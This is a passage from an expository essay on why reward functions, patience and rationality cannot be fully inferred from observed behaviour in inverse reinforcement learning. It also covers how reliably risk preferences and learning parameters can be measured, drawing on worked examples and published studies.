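Suppose the analyst knows τ, γ and where each action leads. Watching the planner for long enough then reveals π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, whatever values the analyst assigns to the states, the formula gives a reward function under which the planner behaves exactly as observed. Their proof supposes that the planner's true values under that reward function differ from the assigned ones. The largest difference could then be no bigger than γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ is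 less than 1.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. Carla's reward function has four entries, one for each action at each office. We can learn only two independent numbers from her behaviour, the share of mornings she stays at A and the share she stays at B. In general, the data leave one number undetermined for each state.

Take γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. Suppose that being at A has a value of 0 for both workers, and that being at B has a value of 1 for Carla and −1 for Dan. The formula gives these rewards:

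| | Staying at A | Leaving A | Staying at B | Leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −0.69 | −1.59 | −0.59 | 0.31 |
| Dan | −0.69 | 0.21 | −0.79 | −1.69 |

Carla dislikes the trip from A, which is 0.9 worse for her than staying put, but being at B is better for her. Dan enjoys the trip and puts up with B afterwards. For both of them, leaving A and staying there have the same total value, and the same is true at B, so they behave identically. Somebody who valued both offices equally and didn't care about the trip would also behave this way. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect assume equal values everywhere, which treats people as if they never looked ahead.

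The ambiguity is worse for a planner who makes no mistakes. How often the planner makes each choice then reveals nothing about how strong a preference is, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

### Using a fitted reward in a new setting

Now suppose roadworks close the lane out of A, so that anyone who leaves A has to turn back and ends up there. Leaving and staying now lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. Staying is better by 0.9 for Carla and worse by 0.9 for Dan, so the model predicts that Carla stays at A on 71% of mornings and Dan on 29%. Dan's reward function fits Carla's behaviour perfectly before the roadworks, but once they begin it gives the wrong prediction of her most likely action.

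Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy models. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour can fail just when a government wants to rely on it. A reward function should avoid this problem, because tastes should stay the same when policy changes, but only if the analyst has the right one.

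How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the intended application.

If a noisy planner's setting stays the same, the ambiguity between reward functions is mostly harmless for planning. While the road is open, all plans that start at a given office tie with one another under Carla's reward function, and they also tie under Dan's. A program that planned Carla's mornings could therefore use either function. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that all the reward functions consistent with a noisy planner's behaviour in one setting have the same optimal plans there.

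They also prove that a learned reward can fail badly in a different setting, especially if rewards may depend on where an action happens to lead. Suppose a bus gets people from A to B on half of all mornings and otherwise brings them back to A. A reward of 1 for trying then fits their behaviour just as well as a reward of 100 for arriving and −98 for being brought back, because both average 1. If the bus becomes 90% reliable, the first still averages 1, but the second averages 80.2. Other pairs that also average 1 at 50% reliability could give any new average. Ruling out rewards that depend on the outcome removes this problem, but transfer can still fail, as the example of Carla and Dan shows.

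### What a second setting adds

The roadworks also let the analyst tell Carla from Dan. Both actions at A now lead to A, so the log odds of staying equal r(A, stay) − r(A, leave), which by the formula is 0.9(V(B) − V(A)). If a worker stays 71% of the time, the log odds are 0.9 and B is worth 1 more than A. The analyst can then calculate all four rewards, up to a constant added to each that never affects a choice.

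Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are generally enough if they differ sufficiently, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. In each setting, the formula gives an expression for r(s, a). If the reward function is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal. This produces one linear equation for each state and action, in which the unknowns are the values of the states in the two settings. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. The free constant always accounts for one of them, so behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent:

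$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. Each T is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under a given action in a given setting, and I is the identity matrix. Three of the four equations from the open and closed roads are independent, which is exactly enough.

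This condition seems to hold quite often. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated cases they tried, each with 18 states and five actions. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the roadworks turned back only one trip in a hundred, a small sampling error in the choice frequencies would cause a large error in V, although the equations would still be independent.

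Observing two people with the same rewards but different patience can also identify the reward. If Carla had γ = 0.5 and otherwise the same tastes, she would leave A on 40% of mornings with the road open, and an equally impatient Dan would leave on 60%. Rolland and colleagues give a simpler condition for this method, that the actions lead to sufficiently different places. The method is hard to apply to real people because the proofs assume that the patient and the impatient person want the same things, and somebody with different patience may well differ in other tastes too.

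Within one setting, the change in behaviour as a deadline approaches can also identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove this by extending a result by Kim and colleagues. The analyst must know what the final state is worth, the rewards must stay the same over time, and the actions must be varied enough. Suppose Carla's job ends after two mornings and nothing later matters to her. On the second morning she has no future to consider, so if she is at A she stays 71% of the time, and Dan stays 29%. In this example, two mornings are enough to identify the reward.

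Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an analyst who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to determine the rewards of even a planner who makes no mistakes, up to a constant and a choice of units. They regard the remaining ambiguity as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. The noisy planner's units come from τ, which Cao and colleagues assume is known. If τ is unknown, the analyst learns only the ratio of rewards to τ, just as single choices reveal only the product of λ and utility differences.

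Some parts of a reward function cannot be inferred from behaviour, however much of it the analyst observes. If it rains regardless of what Carla does, none of her choices can show how much she dislikes rain itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same is true of any variable that changes independently of people's actions, no matter how many settings the analyst sees. The analyst may still be able to predict behaviour in new settings. In a simulated grid world with wind, they could not recover the reward, but observing agents under four wind patterns was enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern. To learn how well off Carla is on a rainy day, however, an analyst would need evidence other than her choices.

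Assumptions about the form of the reward can also fill gaps. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found 552 independent equations where they needed 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the weights became exactly identified. Economists usually make this kind of assumption, but they would get the wrong weights if they chose the wrong quantities. For Carla and Dan, the analyst could assume that rewards depend only on the state, as is common in machine learning. The analyst would then conclude, wrongly in both cases, that neither cares which office they are at.

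### Unknown patience

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows γ. But the formula works for any γ, so the analyst learns nothing about γ from behaviour in a single setting without restricting the rewards. A worker with γ = 0, who never looks ahead, would also split mornings evenly between leaving and staying if both were equally pleasant.

Economists ran into this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, which describe decisions such as when to replace a bus engine or retire. A manager who keeps putting off a new engine may find engines expensive or may care little about future repairs. John Rust pointed out in 1994 that choices alone cannot identify both the discount factor and the utility function in these models. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that utilities are identified once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks and the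 value of one reference option.

The assumed γ can greatly change the inferred preference. Suppose the analyst sees Carla stay at A on 71% of mornings during the roadworks. This implies that a morning of staying at B is worth more to her than a morning of staying at A, by 0.1 if γ = 0.9 and by 0.9 if γ = 0.5.

Her choices at B during the roadworks would help here. Leaving B then means getting stuck at A, and the model predicts that she stays at B 66% of the time if γ = 0.9 but only 56% if γ = 0.5. Economists estimating patience look for changes like this, which alter people's prospects but not what they get from an action now. Such changes are hard to find in real data because most events that affect people's prospects also affect what they get now.

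All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which each period of waiting shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural researchers have found that people are often better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is more than the 0 from going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

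Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting and no mistakes would have to conclude that the naïve person likes owning a gym membership, since nothing else would justify the purchase.

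Even an analyst who knows exactly how the person discounts can't get round the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any setting where episodes eventually end, unlimited data still allow different reward functions that lead to different behaviour under another discount function. The other function need only give a different weight to the next step relative to the current one. This matters to anyone who wants to help the gym member by planning more consistently than the member does, because observed behaviour does not determine what the consistent plan should be. (Carla and Dan are an example too. They behave alike at γ = 0.9 and differently at γ = 0.5, which is also why observing two levels of patience is so informative.)

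### Unknown rationality

An analyst who is also unsure how people turn rewards into behaviour faces a much deeper ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is a rule that takes any reward function and returns behaviour, with all the person's biases built in. They assume the analyst knows the behaviour π perfectly and ask which pairs satisfy p(R) = π.

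Every possible R belongs to such a pair, because one available planner ignores its input and always returns π. Reversing signs gives an especially awkward pair. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to that function's negative. Given −R, −p does what p does given R, so the behaviour is again π. Carla may therefore be a reasonably good planner with the rewards in the table, or a systematically bad one who wants the exact opposite. The person in Rubinstein and Salant's example, who always gets as little as possible of what they want, is an extreme case of the latter.

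Observing behaviour in more settings does not help. During the roadworks, the planner with reversed aims also stays at A on 71% of mornings, and the two descriptions agree in every other setting we could devise. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

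One could reply that a Carla who constantly defeats her own purposes is a contrived hypothesis, and that scientists prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair (p, R) as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair consistent with π, the short instruction "apply p to R" produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.

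But we can build some absurd pairs from π with very little extra code. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always returns π. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs, so the person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three are about as simple as a consistent pair can be, so someone who looked only for simplicity might well conclude that Carla has no preferences, or that she values each of her actions for its own sake.

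The sensible description of Carla is probably more complex than these. It has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires information that π doesn't contain. For example, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which of their own choices were rational. They offer this part as a conjecture, and their result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Adding two minus signs takes almost no code, so the sensible pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

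One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair took very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, be short to write. That seems fair, since a language designed to favour the sensible pair would contain the missing assumption. They also sketch why two measures that count running time would not help.

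### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative, meaning that they concern which rewards, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Analysts can state their assumptions openly. Assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as the logit rule does, rules out both the planner with reversed aims and the planner that ignores its rewards. It doesn't rule out a person who simply values whatever they do. Ruling that out requires limits on the reward function, such as assuming that the driver in the school example cares only about travel time and passing the school. With both assumptions, more data can solve the remaining problems. The theorem therefore doesn't refute estimates from such a model, but it does show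 that part of their content comes from the analyst's assumptions, and that we can't judge from the model's fit whether those assumptions are right.

Some analysts hope to replace these assumptions with a theory of why people err. On one such theory, biases are the best use of limited thinking power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to match those of evolution, which they say is certainly false.

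An analyst can also watch people on tasks where the reward is already known. If we pay Carla for every morning she spends at B and she goes there more often, we have some evidence about how she turns rewards into behaviour. The planner with reversed aims would have avoided B if Carla wanted the money. But she could also hate money and plan badly, so the method must assume that she wants to be paid. This is much easier to accept than an assumption about all of her goals. The method also assumes that she plans the same way on other tasks, which may be false if she thinks harder about paid puzzles than about her commute.

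In principle, a computer could learn a person's biases from such tasks and use them to interpret behaviour where the reward is unknown. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a behavioural model and a reward function in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early, anonymous version of this work a promising first try. The method adapts a noisily rational planner to fit a systematically irrational person. Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Shah and colleagues concluded the approach faces significant practical challenges.

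Evidence from inside the decision process might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but either would make her call rational. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. We would still have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels. In practice we would watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour already relies on assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

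### Wrong models and overlooked options

Skalse and Abate argue that, outside very narrow domains, some of the assumptions an analyst must make about how preferences produce behaviour will always be slightly wrong, because a complete account would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferences go wrong.

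Small errors can matter. If Carla's true γ is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.95, the estimated advantage of a morning at B over a morning at A, based on her choices at A during the roadworks, falls from 0.1 to 0.047. The sign is still right, but the estimate is about half the true size. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated many biases from the psychology literature and found that wrong behavioural models can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce these errors. This is some encouragement to build better models, but we still don't know how accurate a model of real humans needs to be.

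An analyst can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake is possible in the first experiments, where an analyst will infer a β above 0.5 if somebody picks (5, 5) without noticing (8, 2), even though that choice carries no information about guilt.

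Freedman and colleagues used simulated grid worlds to measure how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a human could choose from. The true reward penalises crossing lava and taking a long time. A simulated human picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted that choice while assuming a different set. They then compared the robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew the true set. In the table, regret is how much less reward the mistaken robot earned, and "best option" means the best route in either set.

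| Robot's error about the options | Could the human choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Assumes too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Assumes too many | No | 0.228 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference. The mean can be negative because even a robot that knows the true set is uncertain about the reward, and a wrong assumption can happen to move its estimate closer to the truth. The largest losses, up to 24.7, are in the last row. In the worst cases, the human picked the least bad of several bad routes, while the robot assumed a set in which that route was the worst. The robot then concluded that the human wanted to spend as long as possible crossing as much lava as possible.

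Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. Their figures support this as a way to avoid the worst cases, but assuming more options would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume an option that the shopper never considered. They also chose most of the option sets at random. When they gave the simulated human a more realistic bias, considering only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.666, about three times the average for robots that assumed too many options when the human couldn't choose the best one. This is only one case, but human oversights are probably not random either, so the averages in the table may not predict how much damage those oversights do.

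If several reward functions fit the data, an assistant can avoid relying on just one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward function from the set that fits and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set.

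Suppose a program must decide each morning whether a worker at A should stay or leave during the roadworks, and doesn't know whether the worker has Carla's rewards or Dan's. If it always says "stay", Dan loses 0.9 a morning, and if it always says "leave", Carla loses the same. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 0.45 for either of them. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a given purpose. If the loss is too large, the designer should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. So far, their algorithm handles only one type of problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another.

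The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. The analyst builds the set from a behavioural model, so an error in the model can exclude the true function. In Freedman and colleagues' worst cases, a robot that considered only the seemingly plausible reward functions would have protected the human under all of those but not under the true one.

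## Risk and learning parameters measured twice and on several tasks

An experimenter estimates from Ana's choices between gambles that her risk-aversion coefficient r is 0.5. If that number describes Ana and not just her answers that day, the same gambles should give a similar number two weeks later, and so should a different set of gambles. Test–retest reliability is how closely people's estimates agree when they repeat a task. Convergent validity is how closely their estimates agree across different measures meant to capture the same trait.

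Researchers usually express both as correlations over a group, so what counts is how people compare with one another. If everyone's r rose by 0.2 between sessions, the retest correlation would still be 1. (A stricter statistic, absolute agreement, would fall.)

### How errors lower a correlation

A retest correlation can be low even if nobody's tastes have changed. Suppose the true r has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, and the error in each estimate also has a standard deviation of 0.2. Real differences between people then account for half the variance in the estimates, and two sessions will correlate at 0.5. This share is called the reliability of the measure. *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?* reports errors of roughly this size in a widely used set of lottery choices. In simulations, these errors cut the estimated effect of risk aversion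 on other outcomes to about half its true value.

Errors also lower the correlation between two different measures:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the example of two measures that each have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation between them will be only half the true correlation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true one, provided the reliabilities are right and the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

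Retest and cross-task correlations are more informative together than separately, because a good retest correlation doesn't show that an estimate will be useful in another task. Suppose 20% of the variance in people's estimates comes from a general attitude to risk, 40% from stable habits that matter only in this task, and 40% from error. The retest correlation will be 0.6, because the attitude and the habits both persist. The correlation with another task of the same make-up will be 0.2, or 0.33 after correction for error.

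A high correlation can also be misleading. People may remember their earlier answers, and someone good at arithmetic may do well on two tasks for that reason alone.

### 358 measures of risk preference

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of evidence on risk in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. It covers 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference, which they sorted into three kinds. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks. Frequency measures record how often people say they do risky things, such as drinking or speeding. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

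Bagaïni and colleagues used 74,264 retest correlations to estimate reliability separately from real change over the years. Reliability averaged 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Frequency measures ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking, while behavioural measures ranged only from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investment. Self-reported risk preference was a little less stable than the major personality traits. The behavioural tasks were less reliable than anything else in the comparison, including questionnaires about people's current feelings.

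Only 1,674 of the retest correlations came from behavioural measures, because few surveys repeat them. Most behavioural scores are also simple counts, such as the share of risky choices, so these figures are only indirect evidence about fitted coefficients.

The measures were also weakly correlated with one another, averaging 0.17 over 65,432 pairings. The table shows the averages by kind and the result of roughly applying the formula above to each.

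| Measures compared | Average correlation | Highest possible, given the errors | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Frequency with frequency | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural with behavioural | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Propensity with behavioural | about 0.1 or less | 0.39 | about 0.26 or less |

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that unreliability is the main cause of the disagreement. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and whether they were the same kind of measure accounted for 7.5%. The measures' reliability accounted for less than 1%.

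This argument seems right for the gap between self-reports and tasks, where even the corrected correlation is small. It is less convincing for correlations between tasks. Reliability differs little among the tasks, so it can't explain much about why some pairs agree better than others, but it could still lower all their correlations. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.25, and the observed 0.20 isn't far below that. The correction is crude because it combines averages from different samples. Errors that two tasks share because people did them on the same day would inflate the corrected correlation.

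### A general factor without the tasks

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) gives the strongest evidence that a general risk preference exists. In the study, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures, and 109 of them came back after six months. Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor, a single score that accounts for what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests.

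They found one, and its retest correlation over six months was 0.85, higher than for nearly all the separate measures. It was related to personality traits such as openness and extraversion but clearly distinct from them. This is evidence against the view that people have no lasting attitude to risk.

But the factor came almost entirely from the questionnaires. It explained much of the variance in many propensity and frequency measures, but little or none in the tasks. Across all 39 measures, it accounted for about 19% of the variance. The tasks' retest correlations averaged 0.46, but their average correlations were 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the propensity measures. So the tasks in this study were moderately stable but almost unrelated, as we would expect if they measured habits that matter only in one task.

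The difference from the 0.20 in the larger collection may come from the choice of tasks. Frey and colleagues chose theirs from different research traditions, while surveys may be more likely to include several similar gambles. They also tried correcting the correlations for measurement error. The gap between questionnaires and tasks remained, but some correlations involving tasks became implausibly large, because dividing by a very low reliability magnifies chance variation in the data, so they didn't build a general factor from the corrected correlations.

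In the related field of impulsivity research, self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with reports from people who know the person, while tasks correlate with those reports at only about 0.1. Frey and colleagues cite this as evidence against the possibility that questionnaires agree only because people describe themselves consistently, whether or not the description is true.

### Prospect theory in three tasks

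Scores such as the share of risky choices mix several motives, so the underlying coefficients might agree better than the scores do. Members of the same team tested this by fitting prospect theory separately to three of the tasks that the 1,507 people had completed. One was a price list, a table of choices in which one lottery gets steadily better or worse. Another was a series of lotteries that a program adjusted to each person's earlier answers. The third was a card game in which players turned over cards for points until they chose to stop or hit a card that ended the round with a loss.

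The coefficients did not agree any better across tasks. People's ranks on the same coefficient in different tasks correlated at about 0.12 or less, and the typical values differed widely. The last column of the table shows what these typical values imply for a coin flip that might lose 100 dollars.

| Task | Median exponent on money | Median loss aversion (κ) | Smallest win that would make the flip acceptable |
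|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 0.62 | 1.36 | 164 dollars |
| Adjusted lotteries | 0.86 | 1.64 | 178 dollars |
| Card game | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2 cents |

(Medians of separate coefficients need not describe any actual person, and the calculation weights both sides of the coin equally.) The first two rows are reasonably close. But nobody would accept a coin flip that wins 2 cents or loses 100 dollars, so the coefficients from the card game can't describe how these people feel about losses in general. They describe how people play the card game when we impose prospect theory on their choices.

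Poor parameter recovery, like that in the earlier simulations of prospect theory, probably explains some of the low correlations. But random error wouldn't move the median of 1,507 people from 1.64 to 0.43, though a biased fit could.

The players may also have made their choices differently in different tasks. Prospect theory was the best-fitting model for 81% of people in one of the three tasks but for only 36% in another, where simple expected utility did better. Only 17% of people had the same best-fitting model in all three tasks, and even their choices correlated no more strongly across tasks than other people's.

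### Correcting for error with duplicate questions

A better correction requires better data, such as two measurements of the same preference. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave 4,282 Dutch workers two versions of nearly every measure. If the errors in the two versions are independent, whatever the versions have in common is signal, and an analyst can use each version to remove the error from the other. This method is related to the formula above and works best in large samples.

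Correcting for error greatly raised the correlations between similar tasks. Among three kinds of price list, they rose from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. Correlations between the price lists and a task in which people divided a budget rose only from about 0.21 to 0.30–0.39, and those between tasks and self-reports rose from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. Bokern and colleagues conclude that error explains only part of the disagreement.

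Their design complicates the comparison a little because people did the price lists in one session and the budget task in another. A change of mood between sessions could have lowered those correlations. Also, a person who misunderstood both versions of a price list in the same way would have made the same error twice, and the method counts such repeated errors as preference.

Bokern and colleagues also compared the measures with people's real-life behaviour, using data that came largely from government registers. After correction, people whose stated willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation above average were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, against a base rate of 30%. None of the tasks was detectably related to owning investments. Each self-report question was related to at least six of the seven kinds of behaviour, and each task to at most three.

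This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base financial advice on a lottery coefficient. It doesn't fully support the questionnaires, though, since people who own shares may call themselves risk-takers because they own them. Their answers would then summarise their past behaviour well without measuring the preference behind it.

### Tasks that leave little room for differences

Defenders of laboratory tasks have another explanation for low reliability. Psychologists call a situation strong if it makes nearly everyone act alike. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to test questions that are too easy or too hard to separate good students from poor ones. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks, with their fixed options and exact payoffs, may be strong situations that override people's own tendencies.

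In the first example, real differences and errors both had a standard deviation of 0.2, and reliability was 0.5. If the task makes people behave more alike, so that the standard deviation of real differences shrinks to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.2, even though the experimenter measures each person just as precisely. Similarly, if 98 people out of 100 refuse an even chance of winning or losing 10 dollars, the refusal is a very dependable finding about the group but nearly useless for ranking its members. *The reliability paradox* makes this point about tests of attention and self-control. Many of these tests have low reliability for individuals, but this doesn't mean that the effects they show are fragile or that the tests are invalid.

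Frey and colleagues report that, relative to the average score, people's scores were about as spread out on the tasks (0.30) as on the propensity questions (0.32), which seems to count against the explanation. But that spread includes error, so the real differences between people could still be smaller on the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated measurements to reduce random error. A task with a reliability of 0.25 would need about twelve repetitions with independent errors to reach 0.8. However, repeating the same task also gives a more precise measurement of habits that matter only in that task. In the earlier example, where 20% of the variance is general and 40% is specific to the task, repetition could not raise the correlation between two tasks above 0.33.

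The explanation also justifies using the tasks only for some purposes. An experimenter can use a task that barely separates individuals to test whether a new wording makes people more cautious, but not to estimate a particular person's coefficient.

### Learning parameters with the same name

Psychologists who study learning usually estimate at least a learning rate and a choice precision, λ, for each person. With a learning rate of 0.5, someone who expects 4 points and gets 10 will expect 7 next time. Neither parameter is a preference, but both are part of the behavioural model that an analyst uses to infer preferences. An analyst who takes their values from another task therefore needs those values to hold in the new task.

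In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) had 548 people in the UK complete five tasks online, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. In one task, people chose among four doors whose chances of a gain or a loss drifted over time. In three others, they chose between slot machines, chose between sure amounts and gambles, and decided whether tedious digit sorting was worth the points offered. In the fifth, they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with a bigger chance of reward on one side. Pike and colleagues fitted five models to each task and kept the best one for each.

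Recovery was excellent for most parameters. It was worst for reward sensitivity in the dots task, where true and recovered values correlated at 0.46.

When Pike and colleagues estimated each session separately and compared the results, the average retest correlation was 0.43. They then fitted both sessions in one model that also estimates the correlation between them and accounts for the uncertainty in each person's estimates, instead of treating them as exact. The average rose to 0.64, so a good part of the apparent instability had been estimation error. But three of the four parameters in the dots task had a retest correlation of zero by either method.

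The parameters were much less consistent across tasks. Pike and colleagues had planned to compare learning rates across tasks, and to do the same for precision. The learning rates were unrelated, but only two tasks had one, and one of those was the unreliable dots task, so this was a weak test. The evidence on precision is better. The strongest correlation between any two tasks was 0.23, which rose to 0.35 when Pike and colleagues fitted both tasks in a single model. At 0.35, someone one standard deviation above average on one task would be expected to be about a third of a standard deviation above average on the other. They treat 0.35 as an upper bound because they had picked the best pair. Error can't easily explain why the correlation is so low, because the joint model already allowed for it.

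They also asked whether the parameters group together by name or by task. In the retest data, grouping by task fitted better, though neither grouping fitted well.

### Why learning rates change with the task

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, provide the fairer test of learning rates. They gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 in one session. The average learning rates were so different that they hardly overlapped:

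| Task | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Match butterflies to flowers, with feedback that is sometimes wrong | 0.22 | 0 (set by the model) |
| Find the coin in one of two boxes, which swap roles without warning | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn which button goes with each picture, with feedback that is always right | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The learning rates varied more from task to task than from person to person. Eckstein and colleagues think the demands of the tasks explain this. When boxes swap roles without warning, a learner has to update quickly. In the picture task, the best model also included working memory, which probably accounted for much of the fast learning, leaving the learning rate to describe a slower process.

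The tasks also differ in what a failure means. In the box task, the right box is empty a quarter of the time and the wrong box is always empty. Ignoring the chance of a swap, a player who was 90% sure of a box and finds it empty should still be 69% sure of it. In the picture task, a single failure proves that the button was wrong. A good learner should therefore react mildly to failure in the box task and strongly in the picture task.

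The learning rate after failure fell during childhood in the box task, with a low point at around 13 to 15, but rose into early adulthood in the picture task. A psychologist who had used only one of the tasks could have confidently reported that young people become either less or more responsive to failure as they grow up, depending on the task.

To check whether their method could have detected agreement between tasks, Eckstein and colleagues simulated learners with identical parameters in all three tasks and fitted them in the same way as the real people. In the simulations, every parameter from one task predicted its counterpart in the others. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, the prediction was significantly weaker in real people. The check assumes that the models are right, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that the estimates were too noisy to show any agreement.

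Both precision and the learning rate after a reward were correlated between the butterfly task and each of the others, but not between the box and picture tasks, which had the least in common. However, people with higher precision also missed fewer trials, responded faster and got more answers right, so the correlations between tasks may reflect general competence or willingness to concentrate.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) found a similar result for exploration, meaning people's readiness to try options they know little about. With the usual models, retest correlations over six weeks ranged from 0.11 to 0.51, and one parameter correlated at −0.17 with the parameter of the same name in another task. A count of how often people switched options was more stable than any fitted parameter.

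They then simplified the models and found two factors that the three tasks shared. So at least part of the earlier disagreement came from models with parameters that could substitute for one another. However, the shared factors were closely related to working memory and unrelated to how exploratory people said they were.

### Stable numbers that belong to one task

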